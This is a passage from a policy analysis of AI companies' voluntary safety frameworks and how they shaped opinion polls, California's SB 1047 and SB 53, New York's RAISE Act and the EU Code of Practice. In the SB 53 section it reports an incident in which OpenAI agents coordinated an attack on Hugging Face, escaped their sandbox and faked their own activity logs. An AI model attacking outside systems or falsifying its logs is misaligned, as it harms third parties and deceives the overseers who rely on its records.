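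Maxwell and colleagues also tested for the effect using data on releases of toxic chemicals. They treated growth in conservation group membership as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely, and found that firms cut their releases when membership grew. This supports the part of the model about firms, although larger conservation groups can also embarrass firms directly, even when no law is in prospect. The finding is weaker evidence for the rest of the model, because lower releases don't show that citizens then gave up on regulation.

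In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad (2017) later modelled self-regulation, boycotts and public regulation over time. They find that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays, a drawback that the simple example ignores. Delay probably matters more for AI than for most industries, because AI abilities can change so much in a year.

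### What researchers have tested about AI

Nobody appears to have published the equivalent experiment for AI, in which only some participants read about a company's safety measures and all are then asked whether they want a binding law. Several surveys are similar enough to be useful.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries, in which people judged invented policies whose features the researchers varied at random to measure how much each feature mattered. On average, respondents preferred safety to innovation and government authority to private authority, whatever the AI system was for. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology firms, and respondents in India and South Africa had no significant preference either way. So demand for public control is not universal, and findings from the United States may not apply in countries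 where people regard their governments differently.

In the same study, people who thought AI was risky were more supportive of regulating it, as were people who knew more about it. Trust in technology firms had no significant association with support. This is some evidence against the idea that companies gain freedom from regulation by earning trust.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) suggests that trust in AI companies may affect support for regulation mainly by changing how risky people think AI is. The survey found a link between trust in the companies and views on stronger regulation, but the link became insignificant once the researchers accounted for perceived risk. If trust works this way, a safety report could reduce demand for a law by making AI seem less frightening, even if readers do not come to admire the company. However, the survey measured everything at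 one moment, and it is just as possible that people who are relaxed about AI trust the companies for that reason.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey experiment, asked members of the public and AI researchers to imagine working at a technology company ten years from now and coming to believe that its largest model had experiences of its own. It compared support for the project when the company had safeguards, when it had none, and when safeguards were not mentioned. Support differed between these conditions by far more than chance would explain (F = 81.42, with nearly 1,200 respondents), and the public was 0.29 points less supportive than the AI researchers on a five-point scale. People evidently take account of a company's safeguards. But the survey measured support for the project rather than for regulation, and someone could approve of a careful company and still want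 a law to cover careless ones.

*Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, describes a survey whose respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation. Majorities in both parties still went on to favour five regulatory proposals then before Congress.

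The closest thing to a pre-emption effect in American polling on AI concerns data centres. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that support among voters for banning local data centres fell from 57 to 38 per cent when pollsters offered standards as an alternative. The institute campaigns for AI safety rules, so it had an interest in showing that standards are popular. Still, the drop suggests that many people who back a drastic measure will settle for a milder one when offered it, as Malhotra and colleagues found about the environment. It is not known whether a company's promise would reduce support for a ban as much as a standard did. The same voters preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62 per cent to 24, and required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65 to 22.

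### A public that distrusts the companies

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that by the autumn of 2026, 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 per cent who had none. Only 3 per cent trusted them a lot. The poll also found that 86 per cent favoured requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development.

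Other polls that asked different questions had similar results. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in October that 66 per cent of respondents wanted more regulation, up six points from December 2025. Respondents could choose up to three bodies that they would most trust to regulate AI, and 48 per cent chose independent experts while 21 per cent chose AI companies. In *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026), a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 people, 76 per cent said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, as did 73 per cent of those who use AI daily.

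Polls like these make it easy to sound strict, because respondents don't have to give anything up and hardly anyone will tell an interviewer that guardrails are unimportant. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), a Bloomberg report on the Quinnipiac findings, notes that 69 per cent also thought it important to stay ahead of China, and that it is unclear how people would rank the two aims. The Quinnipiac question about standards avoids this problem better than most because it mentioned a drawback.

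This distrust contradicts the simplest version of the idea that the public gives its acclamation, in which companies publish their safety work and grateful citizens leave them alone. Habermas allowed that benevolent passivity could stand in for applause, but a population in which three out of four people distrust the industry's leaders hardly seems benevolent towards them.

Evidence of passivity is easier to find. When Navigator Research asked people in December 2025 to name the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, only 7 per cent included AI. By October 2026, 21 per cent did, though 61 per cent named inflation and the cost of living. So when companies were writing the first safety frameworks, very few voters were likely to punish a politician for relying on them. In terms of the factory example, organising took a lot of effort compared with how much people cared,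 and the companies did not need to be liked.

Distrust can also get in the way of regulation. In June 2026 Verasight asked 1,690 adults about rules that AI companies had proposed (*Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026). Forty-three per cent thought the proposals were mainly for the companies' benefit, 9 per cent thought they were mainly to protect the public, 15 per cent saw both motives equally, and a third weren't sure. People who suspect the companies' motives might oppose a good law because a company asked for it. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, describes the same suspicion among investors, business rivals and officials, some of whom see the leading companies' calls for oversight as an attempt to preserve their lead. In such cases, the companies' public support for rules may delay regulation more than any safety report does.

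None of these figures measures the effect of the companies' publicity. If 66 per cent of people want more regulation, the share might have been the same without any safety frameworks, or it might have been 80 per cent. The rise since December 2025 could mean that the publicity failed, or that a year of security incidents outweighed it. Only the missing experiment, which would compare otherwise similar people who did and did not encounter the publicity, could separate these possibilities.

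### From survey answers to laws

Even that experiment would leave much uncertain about how the message affects opinion in a real dispute. Random assignment gives strong evidence that a message changed people's answers, because the groups otherwise differ only by chance. But people usually answer minutes after the message, having heard only one side. In a real dispute, the company's critics reply, journalists report broken promises, and most voters never see the document. An effect that is clear in a survey could vanish under these conditions, or it could grow if politicians whom people already trust repeat the company's claims for months.

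Officials answering a survey can say that a voluntary programme makes a law less necessary without having to defend that view to colleagues, donors or voters. Their answers may show what they privately find persuasive, but a legislature's decision also depends on who controls the agenda and what else members want to pass that year.

The largest gap is between public opinion and law. A Quinnipiac poll that ended on 27 September 2026 found that 86 per cent of the public favoured required standards. Two days later, President Trump announced that AI companies would adopt voluntary safety measures in place of new federal rules. The companies had evidently not talked voters out of wanting required standards, but voters' wishes did not decide the policy. Because the poll ended before the announcement, it can't show whether the announcement changed anybody's mind, though the October surveys found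 that demand for regulation was still high.

This makes the officials in the study by Malhotra and colleagues more important for AI than the voters. An official who would rather not legislate may need only a respectable alternative to point to, and a voluntary programme provides one even if most of the public thinks little of it. Surveys of voters can't detect this influence. Evidence for it would have to come from what officials said when they decided against a law and whether they had planned to pass one before the companies made their offer.

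## State laws in California and New York

California's legislature has passed two AI safety bills whose history shows how officials treat voluntary measures when they are considering legislation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, in September 2025. SB 53 was much closer to what the leading companies were already doing, and the public record documents fairly well how that happened.

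### The fight over SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of the later bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, summarises SB 1047's requirements. Before training such a model, a developer needed strong cybersecurity, reasonable measures against critical harm and a way to shut the whole system down. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. An outside auditor would check compliance, and the attorney general could ask for unredacted records.

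If a model killed or injured people or damaged property, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train it, and 30 per cent for a repeat offence. For the cheapest model the bill covered, the maximum penalties were about $10 million and $30 million.

Several of the bill's opponents had just promised something similar. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that pledged not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves. All four lobbied against the bill that summer. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that OpenAI had hired its first lobbyist in Sacramento that spring. The positions are consistent if the companies objected to who would judge the risks, since the pledge left that decision to each company and the bill allowed a court to disagree.

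OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that the bill would slow innovation and push engineers out of California, and that the federal government should set such rules. Anthropic had written in July that it would support the bill if legislators amended it. It preferred to let companies write their own safety plans and to hold them liable if a catastrophe showed that a plan had been poor, rather than have the state enforce safety standards before any harm had happened.

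Wiener took much of this advice. He amended the bill substantially on 15 August in response to industry advice, Bustamante reports in a Council of Europe legal newsletter, dropping a proposed Frontier Model Division and the penalty for perjury. Anthropic's Dario Amodei then told the governor that the new version's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. OpenAI still opposed the bill. The Assembly passed it by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9.

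Eight members of Congress from California also wrote to Newsom against the bill, calling the concerns behind it "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He opened his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) by noting that the state is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models and might give the public a "false sense of security", since a small specialised model could be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on better evidence. The state's chamber of commerce thanked him the same day (CalChamber, 2024).

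Refeudalisation is a poor description of this episode. The companies said openly what they wanted, other people disagreed with them in public, and the governor had to give reasons for siding with them. Anthropic had a large influence on the amendments, but anyone could compare its letter with the new text. Someone who thinks the veto was a mistake, as Wiener does, can still accept that the companies won an open argument as far as the record shows, though what Newsom heard in private is unknown.

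### The governor's experts

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted leading researchers to help the state work out an alternative (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They published a draft report in March 2025, invited comments, and issued the final version on 17 June.

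The group recommended that companies disclose more about risks and safeguards, that outsiders evaluate models, that the state collect reports of incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers. To support disclosure, it cited tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused cancer and hid it. In its comment on the draft, Anthropic pointed out that nothing required AI developers to have a safety policy, even one they wrote themselves, or to tell the public about it, and suggested that a light-touch law could change that.

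People have since moved between the group's circle and the companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie report on how to put SB 53 into practice, lists Cuéllar among its writers and gives Anthropic as his current employer. One of its advisers has gone to OpenAI, and another of its writers to the state office that receives incident reports under the law. Nothing suggests that a later job shaped the 2025 advice. But readers at the time could not fully apply the test about visible interests, because some of these moves had not yet happened.

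Wiener used the report to expand his bill, SB 53, which had begun in early 2025 as a measure on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July he added disclosure requirements for the largest companies, which his office said in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* were based on the experts' recommendations. A July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes amendments that used further recommendations from the report to strengthen the bill's transparency and accountability provisions.

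### September 2025

The movement reversed in the last weeks of the session. "To address opposition concerns", as the committee's September analysis puts it, the bill's backers gave up a good deal:

- independent audits, which were to start in 2030;
- the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers;
- whistleblower protection for contractors, who include many outside testers;
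- public disclosure of risk assessments for models that a company uses only internally;
- a maximum penalty of $10 million, which became $1 million.

They also raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million a year, and limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm.

These changes went into print on 5 September and the committee met on 11 September. It warned in its analysis that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. Wiener later told KQED that he had worked hard with the governor to produce a bill "that he would sign". So a senator, a governor with a veto and whichever opponents they listened to settled the final terms, and the groups that had campaigned for the stronger version had six days to react.

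The last stage of SB 53's passage therefore does badly on the test of where the parties settled the terms. It still does much better than a joint announcement by a ministry and an industry would, because the committee published a list of what had been cut from the bill. A citizen can see that the audits in the July version had been removed by September. The analysis does not show which opponent asked for which cut, or what the legislators got in return.

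One of Newsom's reasons for the veto also looks weaker now. He had faulted SB 1047 for covering only the biggest models, but SB 53, which he signed, uses the same computing threshold and reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The experts had advised against thresholds based on company size, and the trade associations quoted that advice to the legislature. The demand for evidence better explains why Newsom signed, since he now had a report to rely on, but a much lighter law must also have been easier to accept.

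### What SB 53 made compulsory

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and called it a blueprint for other states (Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*). It took effect in January 2026. In one of the findings at the start of *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), legislators say that the major developers have "voluntarily established" the publication of safety frameworks as a best practice. They add that reporting has not been consistent or sufficient, so it must become mandatory.

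The law's central provision requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and protects its model weights. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already covered most of these topics before the law. A developer can use a system card as the report required at release. The table compares the law with leading companies' earlier practices.

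| Subject | Practice before 2026 | Duty under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The leading companies published one by choice | Large developers must publish one and follow it |
| Content of the framework | Chosen by the company | Topics fixed by law, standards still chosen by the company |
| Changes to it | Companies announced some changes and buried others | Publish material changes, with a justification, within 30 days |
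| Report at release | Usual, but sometimes late | Publish before or at release |
| Risks from internal use | Little or no disclosure | Confidential summary to the state, normally every three months |
| Serious incidents | Disclosed if the company wished | Report to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| False statements about catastrophic risk | No law specific to AI | Forbidden, unless made reasonably and in good faith |
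| Penalty | Embarrassment | Up to $1 million per violation |

The law would have applied to some of the conduct that critics complained about. Publishing a model card as late as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro would now be a breach. Anthropic would have to publish a justification for a change like dropping its promise about level 4 tests, if the change was material.

Legislators left the substance of the frameworks to the companies. The committee's analysis states that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". If the fictional company Alder put its promise about biological weapons in its Californian framework and then released a model that broke it, the attorney general could seek a penalty. But if Alder first dropped the promise from the framework, it could release the model lawfully, as long as it published a justification within 30 days of the change. In this respect the statute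 is weaker than Anthropic's 2023 policy, which required the company to publish a change before acting on it.

A legal duty to comply with its own framework also gives a company a reason to put its boldest commitments in a separate, voluntary document. In December 2025 Anthropic published the Frontier Compliance Framework to meet California's requirements and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that could go further. Two months later, it withdrew its pledge to pause from the voluntary policy.

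The $1 million fine is only a fifth of one per cent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and frontier companies earn many times that threshold. The ban on misleading statements may matter more, because a finding that a company misled the public about catastrophic risk would hurt it with customers and legislators. It is unclear how far the ban reaches. For example, Anthropic left evidence about its monitoring out of its public Risk Report of August 2026, and could say that it reasonably withheld this for security. Only a court could settle when such an omission becomes misleading.

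### The first year

The first public allegation of a breach came within weeks, in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model as high risk for cybersecurity, and the group said the company had released it without the special safeguards its framework called for against a model that deceives its developer or sabotages research. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). It said the extra safeguards applied only when a model combined high cyber ability with the ability to work alone for long periods.

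Two years earlier, this argument would have been about whether a company had kept its word, but now whether the company broke the law depends on how a sentence in its own policy is interpreted. That is real progress on the enforcement test. It also rewards vague drafting, because a company that writes an unclear promise can later choose the interpretation that suits it.

SB 53 faced a harder test in the summer, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found a message board that some of them had set up, and 700 joined the attack. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under the law, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB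 53 at all.

Most of this follows from how an incident is defined. An incident counts if someone steals or tampers with model weights and a person is hurt, if a catastrophic harm occurs, or if a developer loses control of a model and a person is hurt. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, except in tests designed to bring out such behaviour.

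KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* takes the exclusion to cover what OpenAI was doing. That reading is open to question, because OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and the agents then faked parts of their own activity logs, which the test was not meant to elicit. The state could perhaps have argued that this was a reportable deception, but its officials took the narrower view.

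The gap dates at least partly to September 2025, when legislators limited the incident categories to cases of actual harm. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He wrote both bills and was running for Congress when he said so, but the older bill did count incidents that only raised the risk of serious harm. Its audits might also have helped. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigated because OpenAI let them in, and they agreed to look at only 18 days and not to assess how well the company's safeguards and response had worked.

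The law would not have made even a reportable incident public. Nobody can obtain the reports through a public records request, and the versions that legislators and the governor see may omit what companies call trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). The office must produce an anonymised summary each year, and the first is due on 1 January 2027 (California Agency Reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). Outsiders who want to respond will learn that some incidents occurred, but not whose models were involved.

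Attorney General Rob Bonta has gone further than the reporting office. He announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). OpenAI had by then notified 100 outside organisations about misaligned activity by its models, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Bonta said that developers who fail to prevent such attacks "can and should be held legally accountable".

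Bonta's strongest legal tools may lie outside SB 53. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a report by Politico, mentions consumer protection, data security and privacy law. It also mentions the binding agreement that OpenAI signed with Bonta's office in 2025 to get its corporate restructuring approved, which requires an internal committee to review each model's safety. The agreement is an odd case under the five tests because the public had no say in its terms, yet it may be easier to enforce than SB 53.

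As of early December 2026, Bonta does not appear to have brought a public case under SB 53 over either the Hugging Face attack or the Midas Project's complaint. A California official can now legally demand the evidence behind an AI company's public statements about safety, but it is not yet clear whether the official will find a breach or whether the public will see the evidence.

The incident changed OpenAI's stated position. The company had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 its global affairs team said the law should go further. An expert consulted by Fortune (2026) thought that OpenAI might want to prevent a catastrophe, but that stricter rules could also hold back its competitors and help repair its reputation with regulators and investors. Readers can judge the proposal without deciding which motive was strongest, but it would help to know which companies each new duty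 would burden.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before SB 53 took its final form. Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it. That September, San Francisco Public Press judged the RAISE Act stronger than SB 53 because New York had largely kept its stiff fines while California had weakened key provisions.

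The comparison was out of date by the end of the year. Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet signed the New York bill, and a New York governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it in the next session. Hochul reportedly proposed replacing most of its text with that of California's law. She signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating with its sponsors, and the legislature passed the agreed changes in 2026.

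| | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power for frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | No ban | No ban |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
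| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
| New supervisory body | None | Office in the Department of Financial Services | None |
| In force | Never in this form | January 2027 | January 2026 |

The most important loss was the ban on release, the only rule in the bill that could have stopped a company from doing something. The other rules required companies to document and report. The fines fell by 90 percent. The sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, will assess the large developers and publish annual reports. California has no such office. If the New York office hires competent staff, its work could test the idea that officials defer to companies because they lack technical knowledge.

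New York's governor and two sponsors negotiated the terms after both chambers had voted. Legislators voted on the result, but they could hardly reopen it without risking the law. In that respect the process was more closed than California's, and the resulting law was a little stronger. Illinois has since enacted a similar law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

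### Campaign money

Investors and companies also spent money to influence who would write the next laws. Leading the Future, a super PAC, began in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million and reported having raised $125 million by the end of the year. A super PAC is an American campaign committee that may raise and spend unlimited money as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future's main backers are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who gave as an individual. The group wants one light national framework in place of separate state laws.

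Public First Action, by contrast, supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Two former members of Congress run it, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving the group $20 million. Meta set up its own political committees, including one for state races in California.

Leading the Future named Bores as its first target when he ran for Congress in Manhattan. By February 2026 its affiliate Think Big had spent more than $1 million against him, and a group linked to Public First Action had spent about $450,000 supporting him. Think Big's advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, whose software the immigration authorities use. Bores says he left the company over its work for those authorities. Joe Lonsdale, a Leading the Future donor, co-founded Palantir.

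This is the clearest match in the state cases for what Habermas wrote about public relations. The backers objected to Bores's AI bill, but the advertisement addressed voters as citizens who cared about immigration. Federal law requires an advertisement to name the committee that paid for it, so viewers saw the name "Think Big". Anyone could look up the donors in filings with the Federal Election Commission, where journalists found them, but most of the people the advertisement was meant to persuade did not see the interest behind it.

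Public First Action is a non-profit and does not generally have to name its donors. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed its gift itself, but a voter who saw an advertisement from one of the affiliated committees would not have learned that an AI company had helped to pay for it. Anthropic's interest is less obvious than that of a company that wants to avoid regulation. It favours rules that it says it already meets, and its rivals can reasonably ask whether such rules cost them more than they cost Anthropic.

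Wiener's congressional campaign has also received hundreds of thousands of dollars from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Mission Local. The donors may simply want AI regulated, as many people who work on it do. But voters should know when a legislator who writes rules for an industry depends partly on its staff for campaign funds.

### Who wrote the rules

There is good evidence that the companies wrote their own rules. The topics in SB 53 are largely those that the leading frameworks already covered, and the statute credits them. Each company still decides how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic told legislators that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and others already followed. Six months earlier, it had suggested much the same arrangement to the governor's experts.

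But most of the industry did not want the law. OpenAI and the trade associations opposed SB 53 even after the September cuts, and the legislature rejected several of their remaining requests. The associations wanted companies to have 60 days to correct a violation without penalty, and they objected to the regular summaries of risks from internal use. The enacted text keeps the summaries, and the right to correct violations was never added to the bill's main duties. Leading the Future's campaign against Bores is also evidence that the industry was not content with the laws such legislators write.

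The first reading tends to leave out Anthropic's stated reason for supporting the law, which was that without one, competing companies could face "growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs." Anthropic weakened its own pledge to pause within two months of the law taking effect. Its argument was therefore sound, but the law it endorsed was too weak to prevent the problem, because it required companies to disclose their policies but didn't stop them from loosening those policies.

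The hardening explanation, in which voluntary practice becomes law and obligations tighten, is only half right. California and New York did turn the companies' practice of explaining themselves into a legal duty, but they mostly left the decisions to the companies. The duties shrank whenever a bill needed a governor's signature, and the provisions that disappeared would have let someone other than the company judge whether a model was safe: the auditor, the ban on unreasonable risk, and the regulator's power to update the rules.

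## The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

Unlike the California and New York statutes, European Union law lets officials judge for themselves whether a model is safe enough. Under the AI Act of 2024, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can test a model, order its developer to reduce the risks, and take it off the European market. But the Act describes developers' duties in general terms, and most of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice. AI companies pressed for changes to both the Act and the code.

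### OpenAI and the AI Act

In May 2023 Sam Altman told the US Congress that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems, and he toured world capitals that spring calling for regulation. Perrigo (2023), in TIME's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, reported what OpenAI had asked for in private, using records the magazine obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests.

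The draft Act reserved its strictest duties, such as human oversight and traceability, for "high-risk" AI. Some legislators wanted to put general-purpose systems like GPT-3 in that category. Three OpenAI employees raised concerns about this with Commission officials in June 2022, and in September the company sent a seven-page White Paper. OpenAI asked legislators to drop an amendment that would have classed a system as high risk if people might mistake its text or images for human work. It also wanted exceptions for some uses in schools and workplaces, such as drafting exam questions for a teacher to check. In the White Paper, OpenAI described its safety measures, called its approach "industry-leading", and appeared to suggest that these measures were reason enough not to class its systems as high risk.

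The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not contain the amendment, but it included an exemption that Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now thought was very close to what OpenAI wanted. Leufer summed up the White Paper as "trust us to self-regulate". OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for an overview of how it deployed systems like GPT-3 safely, that it had commented on the draft based on that experience, and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

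The documents show that the changes followed OpenAI's requests, but not that the requests caused them, since Microsoft and Google had lobbied for much the same changes. The charge of hypocrisy is also weaker than it first looks. OpenAI wrote the White Paper eight months before Altman's tour. A company can also consistently want licences for the most powerful systems while objecting to a strict label for GPT-3. Altman criticised the Act openly in May 2023 and said OpenAI might leave Europe, though he soon withdrew the remark.

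More tellingly, OpenAI told officials that its voluntary safety measures were grounds for a lighter law, a clear case of the pre-emption argument. People who heard Altman ask for regulation learned of this only after a journalist requested the files, so OpenAI did badly on the test of visible interest.

### What a signatory has to do

The Act changed again in December 2023, when negotiators settled its rules on general-purpose AI in a 36-hour session. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory with the German organisation LobbyControl, argues that the negotiators severely weakened most of the binding duties and left important safeguards to a voluntary code. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives a milder explanation, that legislators added general-purpose AI late and so left its rules underspecified.

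All developers of general-purpose models must document them and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce that risk, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of the most capable models.

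Companies that sign the code can show that they comply with the AI Act by following it. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. The Act still applies to companies that don't sign, but according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, they have to show compliance in some other way.

The safety and security chapter follows the pattern of the companies' own safety frameworks. Each signatory writes a framework and gives the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy. For each model, the signatory must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. It tests the model, compares the results with criteria it set in advance, and may go ahead only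 if it finds the risks acceptable. Independent evaluators must normally test the model too. The signatory then sends the AI Office a report on the model, usually by the time of release.

If the fictional company Alder signed the code, it would still write its own definition of "serious help" with a biological weapon, as it would in California. But it would have to justify the definition to the AI Office, which could ask for the test results and run its own tests. Alder would also have to hold back a model that failed its criteria, which SB 53 does not require. The public would see less than the officials, because signatories only have to publish summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce systemic risk.

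### How the drafting worked

The Commission appointed independent experts, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to chair four working groups and draft the code, starting in September 2024. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, reports that there were thirteen experts and about 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society. The chairs published drafts in November, December and March and invited comments on each. They missed the legal deadline of 2 May 2025, and the Commission published the final text on 10 July.

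The model developers also had their own workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that about half of the organisations on the invitation list were American, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The 350 or so organisations not on the list could not attend. Organisers had promised to share the minutes with them, but sources told the investigators that the minutes never arrived.

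In the general meetings, participants submitted questions beforehand on a website where others could vote for them, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves and could react to speakers only with emojis. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of participants but did not get one, so she wrote down the names on her screen and looked them up later to find allies. Civil society groups got a workshop after the third draft, when, according to one participant, officials told them only minor changes were still possible.

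The investigators also looked at the three consultancies that supported the AI Office. One had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, another belonged to Accenture, which works with several developers, and the third was CEPS, a think tank whose paying members included the largest technology companies. Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and summarised comments. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, said such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but may still be a problem for democracy. A summary can change which objections a busy chair notices, so the ties matter even if the consultants wrote none of the code.

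Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, and many of its sources are anonymous. Its account of the workshops is specific, though, and others noticed the same problem. Nemitz and Oueslati's *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) said in June that the Commission was again giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the drafting came to an end. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that others praised the process as inclusive but found it too fast and technical to follow easily.

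The Commission had not answered the investigators' questions when they published in April 2025. In June the two groups complained to the European Ombudswoman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, and said the Commission had still not responded, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). The chairs tried to make the text easier to follow by publishing an explainer and two sets of answers to common questions with the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). They also accepted written comments until 30 March. These steps help with the complaint about technical difficulty but not with the separate meetings.

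Google made the opposite complaint in January 2025, telling the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered the developers. That was true by headcount, and the companies would have to carry out whatever the chairs decided, so some separate discussion with them was reasonable. Circulating the minutes would have been easy and would have met most of the objection to these discussions.

### Whose comments changed the text

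The published drafts make it possible to follow individual provisions. The table traces four of them.

| Provision | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A risk that developers must assess | A risk they may need to consider | Not among the four compulsory risks |
| Copyright in datasets bought or taken from others | Developers must check the data | "Reasonable efforts" to get adequate information | No separate measure |
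| Output that infringes copyright | A prohibition on infringing uses | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk | Technical safeguards to prevent it |
| Performance indicators to measure compliance | Included | Dropped | None |

The strongest evidence of company influence concerns discrimination. Google and Microsoft sent confidential papers to EU governments asking for assessment of this risk to become optional, and the investigators found that the two companies used identical wording. The third draft made the change. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission expressing "great concern", and Fortune (2025) reported that lawmakers who had helped shape the Act feared the Commission might dilute it under pressure from American companies and the Trump administration. The final text didn't restore discrimination to the compulsory list, though developers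 must consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks.

The chairs may have had their own reasons. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most capable models, and much weaker models can also discriminate. Publishing an explanation and the companies' papers with the draft would have let readers judge whether the legal argument or the lobbying was decisive.

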